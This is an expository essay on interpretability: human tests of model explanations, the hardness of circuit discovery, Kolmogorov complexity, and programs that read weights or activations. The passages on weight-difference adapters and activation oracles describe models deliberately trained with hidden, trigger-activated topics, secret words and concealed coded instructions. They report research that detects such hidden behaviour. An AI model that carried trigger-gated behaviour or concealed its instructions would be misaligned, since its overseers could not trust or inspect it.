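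Two amounts fit in working memory on either Miller's or Cowan's estimate, so the limit here seems to have been attention. Participants also had eight facts about each apartment on the screen, whichever model they saw. People given both a clear model and eight facts had the most to read, and in the first two experiments they made the worst guesses about both the model and the prices. The researchers noticed this pattern afterwards and had not predicted it, so it is weaker evidence.

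The experiments don't show that transparency is useless for catching errors, because the researchers used it to design their test. They were looking for a weakness in the model, and they could see from its numbers that it put a high value on bathrooms, so they knew it would overprice an apartment with too many. The same numbers distracted the participants, who were trying to price apartments, from the mistake.

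### Can people predict an image classifier?

A price formula is already close to something people can read. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran tests with 1,150 people on networks that classify images. Participants studied a set of images along with the network's answers and, in most groups, heat maps of the parts that had influenced those answers. They then saw new images without heat maps and guessed what the network would say. The researchers defined

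$$\text{Utility} = \frac{\text{accuracy of people trained with explanations}}{\text{accuracy of people trained without them}}$$

and combined the results of three sessions. A score of 1 means that the explanations made no difference.

In the first of three tasks, participants had to discover that a network distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. The second used a network that sorted leaves in a way that is hard for non-experts to work out. The third used pictures of red foxes and kit foxes, half of which the network had misclassified.

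*CRAFT* (2022) later applied the same tests to a different kind of explanation. The method breaks a network's activations into a small number of concepts and shows people pieces of images that strongly activate each one. It also marks where a concept appears in a new image, so people learn both what the network responds to and where it is in the image.

| Task | Best heat-map method | CRAFT |
|---|---:|---:|
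| Huskies and wolves | 1.34 | 1.53 |
| Leaves | 1.13 | 1.15 |
| Foxes | 1.00 | 0.87 |

On the huskies and wolves, people trained with CRAFT guessed the network's answer correctly about 94% of the time, compared with 62% for people who had no explanations. This large improvement came from giving people better information about a network that had a simple rule to find. On the leaves, CRAFT barely beat the best heat maps, and with around 30 people in each of the original groups, such a small gap is weak evidence that CRAFT is better.

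No method beat the baseline on the foxes. People trained with CRAFT were correct about 52% of the time, close to chance, while people with no explanations were correct 60% of the time. It is unclear from the scores whether no simple rule covered the network's mistakes or there was one that the pictures failed to convey.

Fel gives two reasons for the earlier failure of heat maps. They show which parts of an image a network uses but not what it detects there, a problem CRAFT was meant to fix, and the networks themselves reason too differently from people. When Fel trained networks to imitate human explanations as well as give correct answers, they became more accurate.

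These experiments date from 2018 to 2022, and none tested explanations of a language model. They are evidence about how people handle rules, formulas and pictures. A circuit diagram of a large language model might be easier or harder to use than any of these.

### When an explanation fits people too well

Colin and colleagues also compared their results with standard measures of faithfulness, which score how well a heat map matches the network without involving people. These measures did not predict which heat maps would help people. Still, dropping them and choosing whatever works best on people would be risky.

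Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, distinguishes descriptive explanations, which are as faithful to the model as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some faithfulness to suit the reader's abilities, knowledge or preferences. Herman worries that people understand and trust models more readily when the models match their expectations. If those expectations are wrong, an explanation that repeats the mistake can score well in tests on people. Researchers then publish and imitate the methods that scored well, which spreads the bias.

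One of Herman's remedies is to make an explanation in two steps. Researchers first build the most faithful version they can, such as a decision tree 40 questions deep, and then simplify it for people, perhaps by cutting it to a depth of 10. Anyone can compare the two trees to see how much faithfulness the shorter one loses.

The other remedy is to include people's expectations openly in the score that the explanation-making program tries to minimise. Herman's example is

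$$C\sum_i \left(y_{\text{user}}(x_i)-\hat{y}_{\text{expl}}(x_i)\right)^2,$$

where $y_{\text{user}}(x_i)$ is the result the user expects for input $x_i$, $\hat{y}_{\text{expl}}(x_i)$ is what the explanation predicts, and $C$ runs from 0 to 1 according to how strongly the user trusts their own judgement. The term rewards agreement with the user, which sounds like the very problem Herman describes. The advantage is that researchers can see how much agreement they are buying, and can reduce it. Herman admits that it would be difficult to list every relevant expectation or to measure what each user knows.

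Colin and colleagues' Utility score avoids part of this danger, because liking an explanation doesn't help anyone predict the network's next answer. But it measures only how well people predict outputs, so the false square-root explanation of the sixteen-weight network would get a perfect score.

CRAFT tests the human side and the network side separately. To test whether a concept makes sense to people, the researchers showed them five pieces of images and asked which one didn't belong. Non-experts chose correctly 61% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Their accuracy rose to 67% when the researchers used an earlier layer of the network to split broad concepts into narrower ones.

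To find out whether the network uses a concept, the researchers turn concepts down by random amounts and watch the output $Y$. The importance of concept $i$ is

$$S_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid \text{all other concepts fixed})\right]}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}.$$

The numerator measures how much the output varies, on average, when only concept $i$ changes. If the ratio is near zero, the network hardly relies on that concept, even if people recognise it easily.

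### A race against size

Sarkar argues that as networks grow, explanations must lose more detail and move further away from the predictions they explain. Anything short of a complete record of the calculation leaves something out, and people can take in only so much information from an explanation, so a larger network requires greater compression.

The evidence that too much information overwhelms people is mixed. Sarkar cites a 2013 study by Kulesza and colleagues for this claim, but Lage and colleagues cite Kulesza's work from that year as showing that more complete explanations helped people understand a recommendation system accurately. The apartment experiments are better evidence of overload, though they involved only one kind of model.

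A summary that leaves out more detail can still be closer to a model's predictions. The decision tree that looks up absolute values uses about 5,000 strips, and a tree with ten times as many nodes would use about 50,000. "Drop the minus sign" would leave out ten times as much detail about the larger tree, but it would match that tree's predictions ten times more accurately, because the finer strips follow the true absolute value more closely.

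Sarkar's argument is stronger if extra weights give a network new abilities that each need their own explanation. An explanation of a thousand unrelated skills can't fit into the space that was enough for ten. Whether explanations can keep up as networks grow therefore depends on what the networks use their additional weights for, which we can't learn by counting the weights.

Sarkar thinks explanation may never succeed, but that this matters less than it seems. Astronomers made accurate predictions for centuries with a theory that put the Earth at the centre of the universe, so a model can be useful even if both it and its explanation are wrong. People also rarely want explanations from the systems they use every day, such as film recommenders and search autocomplete.

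Thomson and colleagues suggest that the demand for explanation may partly be resistance to a new technology. People often trust a doctor's diagnosis over a machine's even when the machine performs better, although nobody can fully explain how the doctor thinks. But Thomson and colleagues also say that scientists know much less about how activity in a brain develops than about how a neural network computes, which weakens the comparison. Scientists can check an explanation of a network against its activations, but they can't yet check a doctor's account of a diagnosis in the same way. It would be odd to stop asking for explanations of networks because we can't get equally testable ones for brains.

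Sarkar's reassurance also applies best to low-stakes uses, and companies increasingly build general-purpose models. A person may not care why a model suggested a film, but Sarkar acknowledges that the same model may also be used in decisions where mistakes are serious.

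## Could another kind of intelligence read the weights directly?

People lack the memory and time to read a large network, but another kind of mind might not. Whether the intelligence Fel imagines could decipher weights directly depends on what it means to read them.

A reader might be able to access the weights, store them, run them, predict what the network will do without running it, or understand why the network does it. Computers can already do the first three. At two bytes each, the 1.05 trillion weights of Mistral Large 4 take up 2.1 terabytes and fit on an ordinary hard drive, and a large enough computer can run them. A being with a vast memory and a very fast mind could do all this in its head, but those abilities alone would only let it do what computers already do.

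Speed doesn't remove the need for the other two abilities. Consider prompts of just twenty words, drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are

$$50{,}000^{20} \approx 10^{94}$$

of them, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Most are gibberish, but the sensible ones are still too many to try one by one. To know what the model does in general, even a very fast reader needs a statement that covers many inputs at once, as "drop the minus sign" does for the sixteen-weight network.

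In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi list ways people are limited compared with future AI systems, including memory, processing power, bandwidth, speed and perhaps attention. They also state a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its strong form is that people could understand everything that matters to how such a system behaves, given enough time, concise explanations and aids such as memory devices. If that is true, a superior reader would understand the system sooner but wouldn't learn anything important that people couldn't.

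Yampolskiy is less hopeful. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, he describes rating an algorithm by the minimum intelligence needed to understand it, and he predicts a barrier at concepts that require an IQ above 250, because no one has ever tested that high. The number is weak evidence of a barrier because an IQ score ranks people against each other. It doesn't measure how much memory a concept demands or whether someone with a notebook and ten years could master it.

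*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) gives a more exact version of the same idea. It defines a function as interpretable if its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program for it, is below a threshold $k$ that represents the reader's cognitive capacity. A more capable reader has a larger $k$. But no procedure can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, so a reader that works by computation can't always tell whether a network's complexity is below $k$, however large $k$ is.

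### Predicting everything and missing something

In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew the position of everything in nature and all the forces at work. If it could also analyse this information, he wrote, nothing would be uncertain to it, and it would see the future as clearly as the past. Later writers called it Laplace's demon. A neural network would be easy for it to analyse, since the weights are all recorded and the arithmetic is short compared with what it would take to calculate the history of the universe.

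In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett imagined Martians who predict human behaviour from physics alone, with no notion of beliefs or desires. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, they can predict every movement of his fingers on the telephone and every vibration of his vocal cords. But countless other finger movements, or another broker's voice, would have had the same effect on the market. Dennett argued that if the Martians don't see this, they have missed a real pattern.

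He also imagined a prediction contest. A woman answers the phone and tells her husband to pick up a bottle of wine, since he is bringing his boss home to dinner. A human listener predicts that a car will soon stop outside and that two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. A Martian can predict this too, but only by calculating an enormous number of physical interactions. Without the idea that people want things and make plans, the Martian would find the human's success baffling.

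Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) defines a pattern in some data as real if there is a description of the data more efficient than listing it bit by bit, whether or not anyone has found that description. One of his examples is the Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on and off according to a simple rule about their neighbours. One arrangement of five squares, called a glider, reappears every four steps one square further along the diagonal. Finding where it will be after 400 steps by updating every square on a 200 by 200 grid takes 16 million updates. Someone who knows about gliders can divide 400 by four and predict that it will have moved 100 squares along the diagonal. This method is riskier, because another object might be in the way, but someone could update every square correctly without noticing that anything was moving.

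The sixteen-weight network shows how a reader of weights could end up in the Martians' position. Doubling the weights going into one of its neurons and halving the weights coming out leaves the network's answers unchanged. Other factors work too, so infinitely many lists of weights do the same job in the same way. A reader that only stored and ran these lists would treat each as a new network. It wouldn't need an explanation to get the right answers, but it would lack one because it wouldn't know what these networks have in common.

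A good reply is that such a reader could find the patterns too. Dennett's Martians miss something only if they fail to see that other finger movements would have had the same effect. A being that can calculate Wall Street atom by atom can also repeat the calculation with different finger movements and compare the results. Similarly, a reader of weights could alter them, see which changes matter, and arrive at "drop the minus sign".

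The reply seems right, but it means that an intelligence reading the weights would have to search for patterns, as human researchers do. Its advantage would depend on how much a better mind can speed up that search.

### What it costs to find a circuit

Suppose the reader wants the smallest circuit that accounts for one of the network's answers. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, posed this search as a yes-or-no question. Given a network, an input and a number $u$, is there a set of at most $u$ neurons that produces the same output on that input when the rest of the network is removed?

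Checking every set of neurons is infeasible. A network of 100 neurons has $2^{100}$ possible sets, or about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$. A machine that checked a billion billion of them every second would need 40,000 years. Each extra neuron doubles the number of sets, so a machine a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more neurons in the same time.

Adolfi and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard, so a cleverer method that solved it quickly would also give a quick method for a large family of famous problems for which nobody has found one. A method is quick if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it. All the results that follow assume this belief, which is written P ≠ NP.

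One of their proofs starts from a problem about groups of acquaintances. Given a list of which guests at a party know each other, are there $k$ guests who all know one another? Adolfi and colleagues build a network with one neuron for each guest, one for each pair who know each other, and two more. They set the weights so that the network has a working circuit of size

$$k + \frac{k(k-1)}{2} + 2$$

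exactly when the party has such a group. For four guests, that means 4 neurons for the guests, 6 for the pairs and the extra 2, or 12 in all. A quick way to find small circuits would therefore be a quick way to find groups of mutual acquaintances, which is one of the problems that have resisted attack.

Restricting the search to small circuits helps less than one might hope. There are about $2 \times 10^{63}$ ways to choose 12 neurons from a million, and under a further standard assumption, no method can make the explosive growth in running time depend on the circuit's size alone. Finding a nearly smallest circuit is also hard. Adolfi and colleagues showed that no fast method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the minimum, or meet every percentage margin the reader might set.

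The same three researchers classified many more questions in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025). The table gives some of their results for cases where the reader cares only about a known, limited set of inputs. A "working circuit" is one that reproduces the network's output by itself.

| Question about the network | Is there a quick method? |
|---|---|
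| Which neurons respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another? | Yes |
| What is one working circuit, of any size, and one neuron it can't do without? | Yes |
| Is there a working circuit of at most $u$ neurons? | No |
| Can removing at most $u$ neurons change the output? | No |
| Are there $k$ neurons such that every working circuit uses at least one? | No |
| Does the output survive the loss of any $k$ neurons from a chosen group? | Only if the group is small |

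The second question is manageable because we can remove neurons one at a time until the output changes, then put the last one back. The remaining circuit works, but fails without that neuron. This takes at most one trial per neuron, though the circuit may still contain thousands of unnecessary neurons.

Requiring a small circuit to match the network on every possible input makes the problem harder still. Programmers can translate the one-input problem into satisfiability, a well-known puzzle for which they have good software, but they can't efficiently translate the every-input version unless another standard conjecture is false. Adolfi and colleagues think this gap partly explains why circuits that look faithful on test data are often unfaithful on other inputs.

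These limits apply to any reader with finite resources. Adolfi and colleagues analysed the questions themselves, not particular methods of answering them, so the results hold for people, machines or both working together. A faster mind with more memory could handle somewhat larger networks before running out of time. Laplace's demon escapes these limits only because Laplace gave it unlimited powers of analysis. Access to every weight doesn't remove the difficulty. In *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) reached a similar conclusion about brains, finding that a hard computational problem would remain even without many of the other obstacles researchers face.

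### Trained networks and the worst case

An NP-hard problem has no quick method that works every time, but some methods may work quickly on the cases that people care about. For example, software often solves large practical cases of satisfiability. The network in the proof was not trained, and its weights encode a list of party guests. Trained networks may have a structure that makes their circuits easier to find.

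Adolfi and colleagues accept that this is possible but think the evidence so far is against it. Methods for finding circuits often disagree, and the circuits they find are often unfaithful or larger than necessary. We would expect this if the problem were hard in practice. But a trained network might also contain many circuits that do the same job, in which case it would be easy to find one and unsurprising that two methods found different ones. We can't tell from the disagreements alone which explanation is right.

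Their proofs also don't rule out easier ways of reading a network. A popular method for finding circuits automatically removes one component at a time and leaves it out if the network's behaviour barely changes. This method runs too quickly to be finding the smallest circuits reliably. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that it finds the more modest kind in the second row of the table, and that such circuits are still useful. Their results on approximation concern the size of a circuit. They leave for future work whether a circuit is easier to find when its output only has to be close to the network's, as is the case for most explanations people use.

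In *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, Oh (2024) grants that such proofs rule out strong guarantees of faithfulness except in restricted cases. But like Chirimuuta, he thinks scientists can learn from simplifications, and he extends this to approximate explanations of networks, as long as scientists admit the limits and test the results. He is mainly defending the use of networks to study something else, such as a disease. A biologist can test a hypothesis about a disease in the laboratory even if the explanation that suggested it misdescribed the network, but someone studying the network itself has no such independent check.

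### Machines that read weights

Some programs can already read weights in a limited way, though none is anything like Laplace's demon. In *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020), Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues trained 120,000 small image classifiers, then trained other models to predict each classifier's accuracy without running it. Simple statistics of the weights were enough to rank the classifiers very well. Such a predictor can pick out the more accurate of two classifiers without showing how either one recognises a cat.

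In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights. When they attach it to a model that has had further training and ask what the model was trained on, the model describes the change in words. A list of changed weights, like the one Mistral's engineers could draw up, doesn't provide such a description.

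To train and test the adapter, the researchers made 4,760 models with known changes. Each had a hidden topic, such as American basketball, and was supposed to bring it up only when a message began with a code containing three secret digits. The researchers kept 100 of these models for the test and trained the adapter on the rest. Another language model scored the descriptions from 1 to 5. For one small model, the adapter averaged 4.76. Asking the altered models directly what they had been trained on scored 1.21, and guessing from their replies to twenty ordinary questions scored 1.38. The adapter did almost as well when the researchers replaced the code with an invisible character that had not appeared in its training.

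A second adapter learned to recover the headline behind a set of news stories and scored 4.22. When the researchers swapped the two adapters, the topic adapter scored 1.25 on headlines and the headline adapter scored 1.22 on topics, little better than the models scored when asked directly. Each adapter had learned to answer one kind of question about one kind of change, and a real update to a commercial model involves many kinds of change at once.

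An adapter trained to report the secret digits instead of the topic got none right in 100 attempts on each of five models. Goel and colleagues suggest that working backwards from a behaviour to its trigger may be a harder type of problem, though they call this partly speculation. They compare it to recovering a password from a program that stores it only in scrambled form. Anyone who reads the program can see that the right password makes it answer "yes", but finding that password could take impractically long. If they are right, even a much more capable reader might know everything about how a network checks for a trigger and still not know what the trigger is.

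The adapter may not read weights at all. It becomes part of the altered model and runs with it, rather than receiving the weights as a list of numbers. Goel and colleagues leave open whether it works mainly on the changed weights or on the activations they produce.

### Machines that read activations

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about the activations of another model, usually the one it began as a copy of. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built several. A user writes a question with empty slots in it, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", and the researchers' program adds activations from the model under study at those slots. If $\mathbf{v}$ is an activation vector from that model and $\mathbf{h}$ is what the oracle would normally have at the slot, the new value is

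$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \|\mathbf{h}\|\,\frac{\mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{v}\|}.$$

The scaling makes the added part as large as the oracle's own activations, whatever its original size. The oracles learned from about a million examples. Some were questions about the instructions a model had received, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest were tasks of predicting the words just before or after the ones that produced the activations.

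Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on models that had received further training and had not been used to train the oracles. In one test, researchers had trained 20 models to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another, models followed coded instructions they had been trained not to reveal, and the oracle's lead was smaller, 59% to 52%.

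A third test used models that had learned facts about invented people, such as their favourite foods. Given only the activations from a sentence containing the person's name, oracles for three openly available models got about 14% of the facts right, and one for Claude Haiku 3.5 got 35%. When asked directly, the openly available models could answer more than 80% of such questions. The oracles therefore missed most of what those models had learned, although Karvonen and colleagues note that the activations may not have robustly contained the knowledge.

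They acknowledge that an oracle gives an answer without showing how it got there, and that it doesn't let a researcher trace a mechanism or build up knowledge of one piece by piece. It also often guesses wrongly and hasn't been trained to express doubt.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to fix some of these problems. One was that an oracle can reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that, which anyone with the text could do. They therefore split passages of a model's step-by-step reasoning in two and trained the oracle to answer questions about the second part using activations from the first. This and other changes raised the oracle's chance-adjusted score on their new tests from 0.244 to 0.435. They still describe the gain in capability as marginal, and say that the oracles frequently make things up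 and that in many settings a user could learn as much by reading the model's written reasoning.

Some of their results suggest that the oracles pick up more than their answers show. On one set of yes-or-no questions, an earlier oracle nearly always answered "no" and was right half the time, no better than chance. But it tended to give "yes" a higher probability when "yes" was correct than when it wasn't. Ranking cases by that probability would put a true case above a false one about 83% of the time.

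A user therefore needs some way to tell good answers from bad ones. Bauer and colleagues asked for the secret word ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed. About a fifth of the cases passed this filter, and 94% of the answers kept were correct, compared with 47% without it. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways to estimate confidence on the same kind of task. When the user could list the possible answers in advance, having the oracle score each one worked best. When the oracle had to answer freely, agreement across twenty attempts gave the best-calibrated estimate. Asking an oracle to state its confidence as a number was useless for all four they tested.

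Bauer and colleagues expect more from natural language autoencoders, a newer method that trains models to put activations into words. Agreement between attempts also can't reveal what an oracle always omits. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines oracles that develop blind spots for particular concepts after further training, and it distinguishes what the activations represent from what the oracle can put into words. A concept missing from an oracle's output may be absent from the activations, or the oracle may be unable to report it.

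## What does it mean to call a network simple or complex?

If a network has no short description, neither a human nor a machine can find one. Large networks have short descriptions under the hidden-simplicity hypothesis but not under the genuine-complexity hypothesis. To judge between the two, we need a way to measure complexity. Counting the weights is unreliable because a simple network can have more of them than a complicated one.

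### Twelve weights and sixteen

Fel's absolute-value network is an example. If ReLU stands for the rule its neurons use, which replaces negative numbers with zero, then

$$|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x).$$

Each of the two inputs needs its own pair of neurons. Each neuron has two incoming and two outgoing weights, so the four neurons have sixteen weights in total.

The version with three neurons has only twelve. To see what goes wrong, suppose someone sets its weights by hand, using two neurons for the first input and leaving a single neuron, $\text{ReLU}(x_2)$, for the second. Given 2 and −7, the activations are 2, 0 and 0. They are the same for 2 and −1, so the network must give both pairs the same answers. If the inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the best estimate of $|x_2|$ that this network can make, measured by average squared error, is about

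$$0.61\,\text{ReLU}(x_2) + 0.52\,|x_1|.$$

It uses the size of the first input to guess the size of the second, even though the two are unrelated, because a rough positive guess is better than guessing zero. For inputs 2 and −7, it returns 2 and about 1.

No other choice of weights would fix this. The two inputs can be treated as a point on a map, with zero and zero at the centre. Fel's neurons add no constant, so each is active for exactly half of all compass directions. With three neurons, an average of one and a half are active, so in some directions at most one is active. The network's answers there depend on a single number, which can't determine two absolute values that vary separately. With four neurons, the network can have two active in every direction.

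The larger network therefore has the shorter description, "drop the minus sign", while the smaller one needs awkward multipliers or something similar. Fel offers the example as an intuition, not a proof, and it doesn't extend to every larger network. The fourth neuron helps because the task requires it, but a million more neurons with outgoing weights of zero would add four million weights without changing the network's output.

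The number of weights is at best an upper limit on a network's complexity, since listing the weights is only one way to describe the network. Researchers could get a tighter limit by finding the smallest network that does the same job, but *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) shows that this is computationally hard even with only two layers between input and output.

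### The shortest program

Kolmogorov complexity measures the shortest description directly. For an object $x$, such as a string of zeros and ones, it is

$$K_U(x) = \min_p \{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\},$$

where $U$ is a computer that can run any program, $p$ is a program that prints $x$ and stops, and $\ell(p)$ is the program's length in bits. A million zeros have low complexity, because a one-line program can print them. So do the first million binary digits of pi, although they look random.

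A sequence of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits but fewer than $2^{n-10}$ programs shorter than $n-10$ bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be produced by a program more than ten bits shorter than the string.

The definition seems to depend on the choice of computer or programming language. The invariance theorem, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin discovered independently in the 1960s, limits how much this matters. For any two universal computers $U_1$ and $U_2$ there is a constant $c$ such that, for every $x$,

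$$|K_{U_1}(x) - K_{U_2}(x)| \le c.$$

This is because a programmer can write an interpreter that lets $U_2$ run programs written for $U_1$. Adding the interpreter to the shortest $U_1$ program for $x$ gives a $U_2$ program for $x$. The shortest $U_2$ program is therefore longer by at most the length of the interpreter, which doesn't depend on $x$.

The constant can still be enormous. Someone could invent a programming language with a built-in command that prints every weight of Mistral Large 4, and in that language the model's complexity would be a few bits. The theorem would still hold, but $c$ could be nearly 17 trillion bits because the interpreter would have to contain the model. For ordinary programming languages, the constant is small enough to ignore when the object is large. But nobody knows how large it would be between a programming language and the ideas in a person's head, and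 explaining a network to someone requires translating from one to the other.

A network's complexity also depends on whether we are describing its weights or the function it computes, which may be far simpler. Even the shortest program for that function may be no guide to the steps inside the network, just as squaring a number and taking the root is no guide to how Fel's network works.

### What nobody can prove

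No program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. If a million-bit program could do this, a second program could use it to examine strings in order and print the first one with a complexity above a billion bits. The second program would be only slightly longer than a million bits, yet it would print a string that no program under a billion bits can print.

In *Information-Theoretic Limitations of Formal Systems* (1974), Chaitin used a similar argument to show that there is a limit on what mathematicians can prove. A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference, precise enough for a computer to check every proof. A program could list the system's proofs until it found one showing that some particular string has a complexity above $L$, and then print that string. The program only has to contain the axioms, the rules and the number $L$. If $L$ is larger than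 the program's length in bits, and the system proves only true statements, then no such proof can exist, because the program would find it and print a string of complexity above $L$ using fewer than $L$ bits.

The counting argument shows that almost all long strings have a complexity above $L$, but the system can't prove this about any particular string. A program that lists the proofs of standard mathematics would probably fit in a few thousand bytes, so $L$ is tiny compared with the 2.1 terabytes of Mistral Large 4.

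A single discovery could therefore prove that a network's weights have a short description. Someone would only have to write down a short program, run it and check that its output matches the weights. But no one can prove in general that a short description doesn't exist, however long people have searched without finding one, so opponents of hidden simplicity have to rely on evidence. This difference doesn't make hidden simplicity more likely.

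The asymmetry is weaker in practice than in theory. Chaitin's limit applies to programs in general, with no restriction on how long they run. In a narrower language, people can prove that no short description exists, as with the compass argument for networks with three neurons. With limits on length and running time, a computer could also try every program, but there are more than $2^{2{,}400{,}000}$ possible descriptions of up to 300 kilobytes, a number with over 720,000 digits.

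A short description is not always easy to confirm, either. Comparing two lists of weights is straightforward, but a language model has too many possible prompts for anyone to check a description of its answers against every one.

### A short recipe for millions of weights

Even a short, complete and correct description may not help us understand a network. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) points out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects. Students on deep learning courses can understand the code, but nobody can say how the trained network, with its millions of weights, tells a cat from a dog.

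Anyone with the code, the training data and the seed that determines the random starting weights can repeat the training and get the same weights. They would also have to fix details such as the order in which the computer adds numbers, which affects rounding. Together, these completely describe the weights. The description is usually long, because a collection of photographs, for example, can take up much more space than the network trained on it.

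Sometimes the training data have a short description too. In 2017 DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero to play the board game Go using only games it played against itself, so the rules of Go and the training program were enough to generate the data. Both were tiny compared with the network's millions of weights, but a player can know them without knowing why the network rates one move above another.

Lillicrap and Kording suggest a demanding test for a helpful description of a network, which is that it should let people write a capable network directly, without training it. "Drop the minus sign" passes, since anyone who understands it can choose the sixteen weights by hand. When they wrote, no such description existed for networks that play Go or recognize photographs. They reported that researchers could not readily compress image classifiers trained on ImageNet below about 100,000 adjustable numbers,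 with one possible exception, and that the compressed versions were no easier to understand.

Lillicrap and Kording think neural networks are complex mostly because the world is. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song is about red ones. These facts don't follow from any general principle, and people know similar things about thousands of other objects. A network that matches human performance has to store a great deal of such information. Lillicrap and Kording also doubt that a brain can be summarized in the way that temperature and pressure summarize a gas. Atoms of a gas are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life.

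Lillicrap and Kording propose studying how a network learns instead of what it has learned. The architecture, the learning rule and the measure of error that training is meant to reduce all fit into short equations. People who understand these can change them and use them on new problems. The weights of a trained network are of little use for anything except the task it already does. Lillicrap and Kording say neuroscientists should likewise ask how the brain learns to work.

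This is good advice for building networks, but it doesn't explain a particular one. The same code can produce either a safe model or one that has learned from hospital records that asthma protects people from pneumonia. Someone who knew only the learning rule couldn't tell which model they had. The difference comes from the data, and Lillicrap and Kording concede that nobody can convey the data in a useful way. Someone who listened to a list of every image and label would still not grasp the dataset as a whole.

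### Short programs that take too long

Lillicrap and Kording contrast Go with tic-tac-toe. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. They say nobody knows a compact way to judge a position in Go, and that unbeatable play would need an unknown but very large number of rules.

Perfect Go, however, is simple by Kolmogorov's measure, because a short program can try every continuation to the end of the game and choose the best move. The program would never finish in practice, since Lillicrap and Kording put even the number of reasonably probable games at around $10^{1600}$. They use "compact description" to mean one that is both short and quick to use.

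The physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure of this difference in *Logical Depth and Physical Complexity* (1988). The logical depth of an object is, roughly, the time that the fastest of its near-shortest programs takes to produce it. A million zeros are shallow because a short program prints them quickly. A million coin flips are also shallow, because their shortest program just contains the flips and prints them. An object is deep if it has a short description but takes a long calculation to produce. AlphaGo Zero's weights may well be deep, though someone might find a quick and equally short way to generate them.

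Fel mentions another measure, from Leonid Levin, which adds a charge for the running time $T(p)$ to the length of the program:

$$K_{\text{Levin}}(x) = \min_p \{\ell(p) + \log T(p) : U(p) = x\}.$$

Because the measure takes the logarithm of running time, a huge increase in time adds little to the score. With base-2 logarithms, a program of 1,000 bits that takes $2^{80}$ steps scores 1,080. A program of 1,200 bits that takes $2^{20}$ steps scores 1,220, which is worse. On a computer that performs a billion steps a second, the first would take 38 million years and the second about a millisecond. A person choosing between them as explanations would prefer the second, despite the extra 200 bits to read.

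### Simplicity in a person's own terms

To judge whether people can understand a network, we need a measure of complexity that accounts for what they already know. Mathematicians write $K(x \mid y)$ for the length of the shortest program that produces $x$ when given $y$ as input. If $y$ stood for everything a reader knows, a familiar idea such as sarcasm would add only the few bits needed to name it, while an unfamiliar one would add as many bits as its definition. Nobody can write down such a $y$, but we can estimate $K(x \mid y)$ by writing an explanation in ordinary language and measuring its length.

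We also have to say how much of the network's performance the explanation accounts for. The usual score for a language model is its loss, which measures how surprised it is by the correct next piece of text. If the model gave that piece a probability $q$, the loss is

$$-\ln q,$$

averaged over many pieces of text. The unit is the nat. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to a typical probability of about 13.5%, and a loss of 2.5 nats to about 8.2%.

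Suppose a network has 100 billion weights and predicts text with a loss of 2 nats. Someone studies it and writes a 300-kilobyte manual, about 50,000 words of English, that lets people predict text with a loss of 2.5 nats. At two bytes per weight, the network takes up 200 gigabytes, so the manual is more than 600,000 times shorter. In this sense the network would be very simple, because most of what it does would fit into a short book.

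How impressive this is depends on the baseline. Compared with blind guessing among 50,000 equally likely pieces of text, which gives a loss of 10.8 nats, the manual recovers 94% of the network's improvement. But much of that improvement comes from crude facts such as which words are common. Half a nat is a large gap between language models, and what the manual misses may include the abilities people most want to understand.

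No one has written such a manual, and there is reason to doubt that anyone could. A neural network of only 300 kilobytes would predict text with a loss far above 2.5 nats, so the manual would have to use its space much better, which it could do only by relying on what its readers already know. If what the network has learned doesn't fit people's categories, the manual will be much longer.

An explanation's length burdens the reader, and so does the work of learning and applying it. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020) proposes that machine-learned rules help people only within a "cognitive window", where people can learn the rules with a limited search through the possibilities and apply them with little enough mental work. The paper estimates the work of applying them with a measure based on Kolmogorov complexity, calculated from the parts of the rules after removing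 repetitions. By this standard, a 300-kilobyte manual that took a week of calculation for each word would not be an effective explanation.

### What accuracy costs

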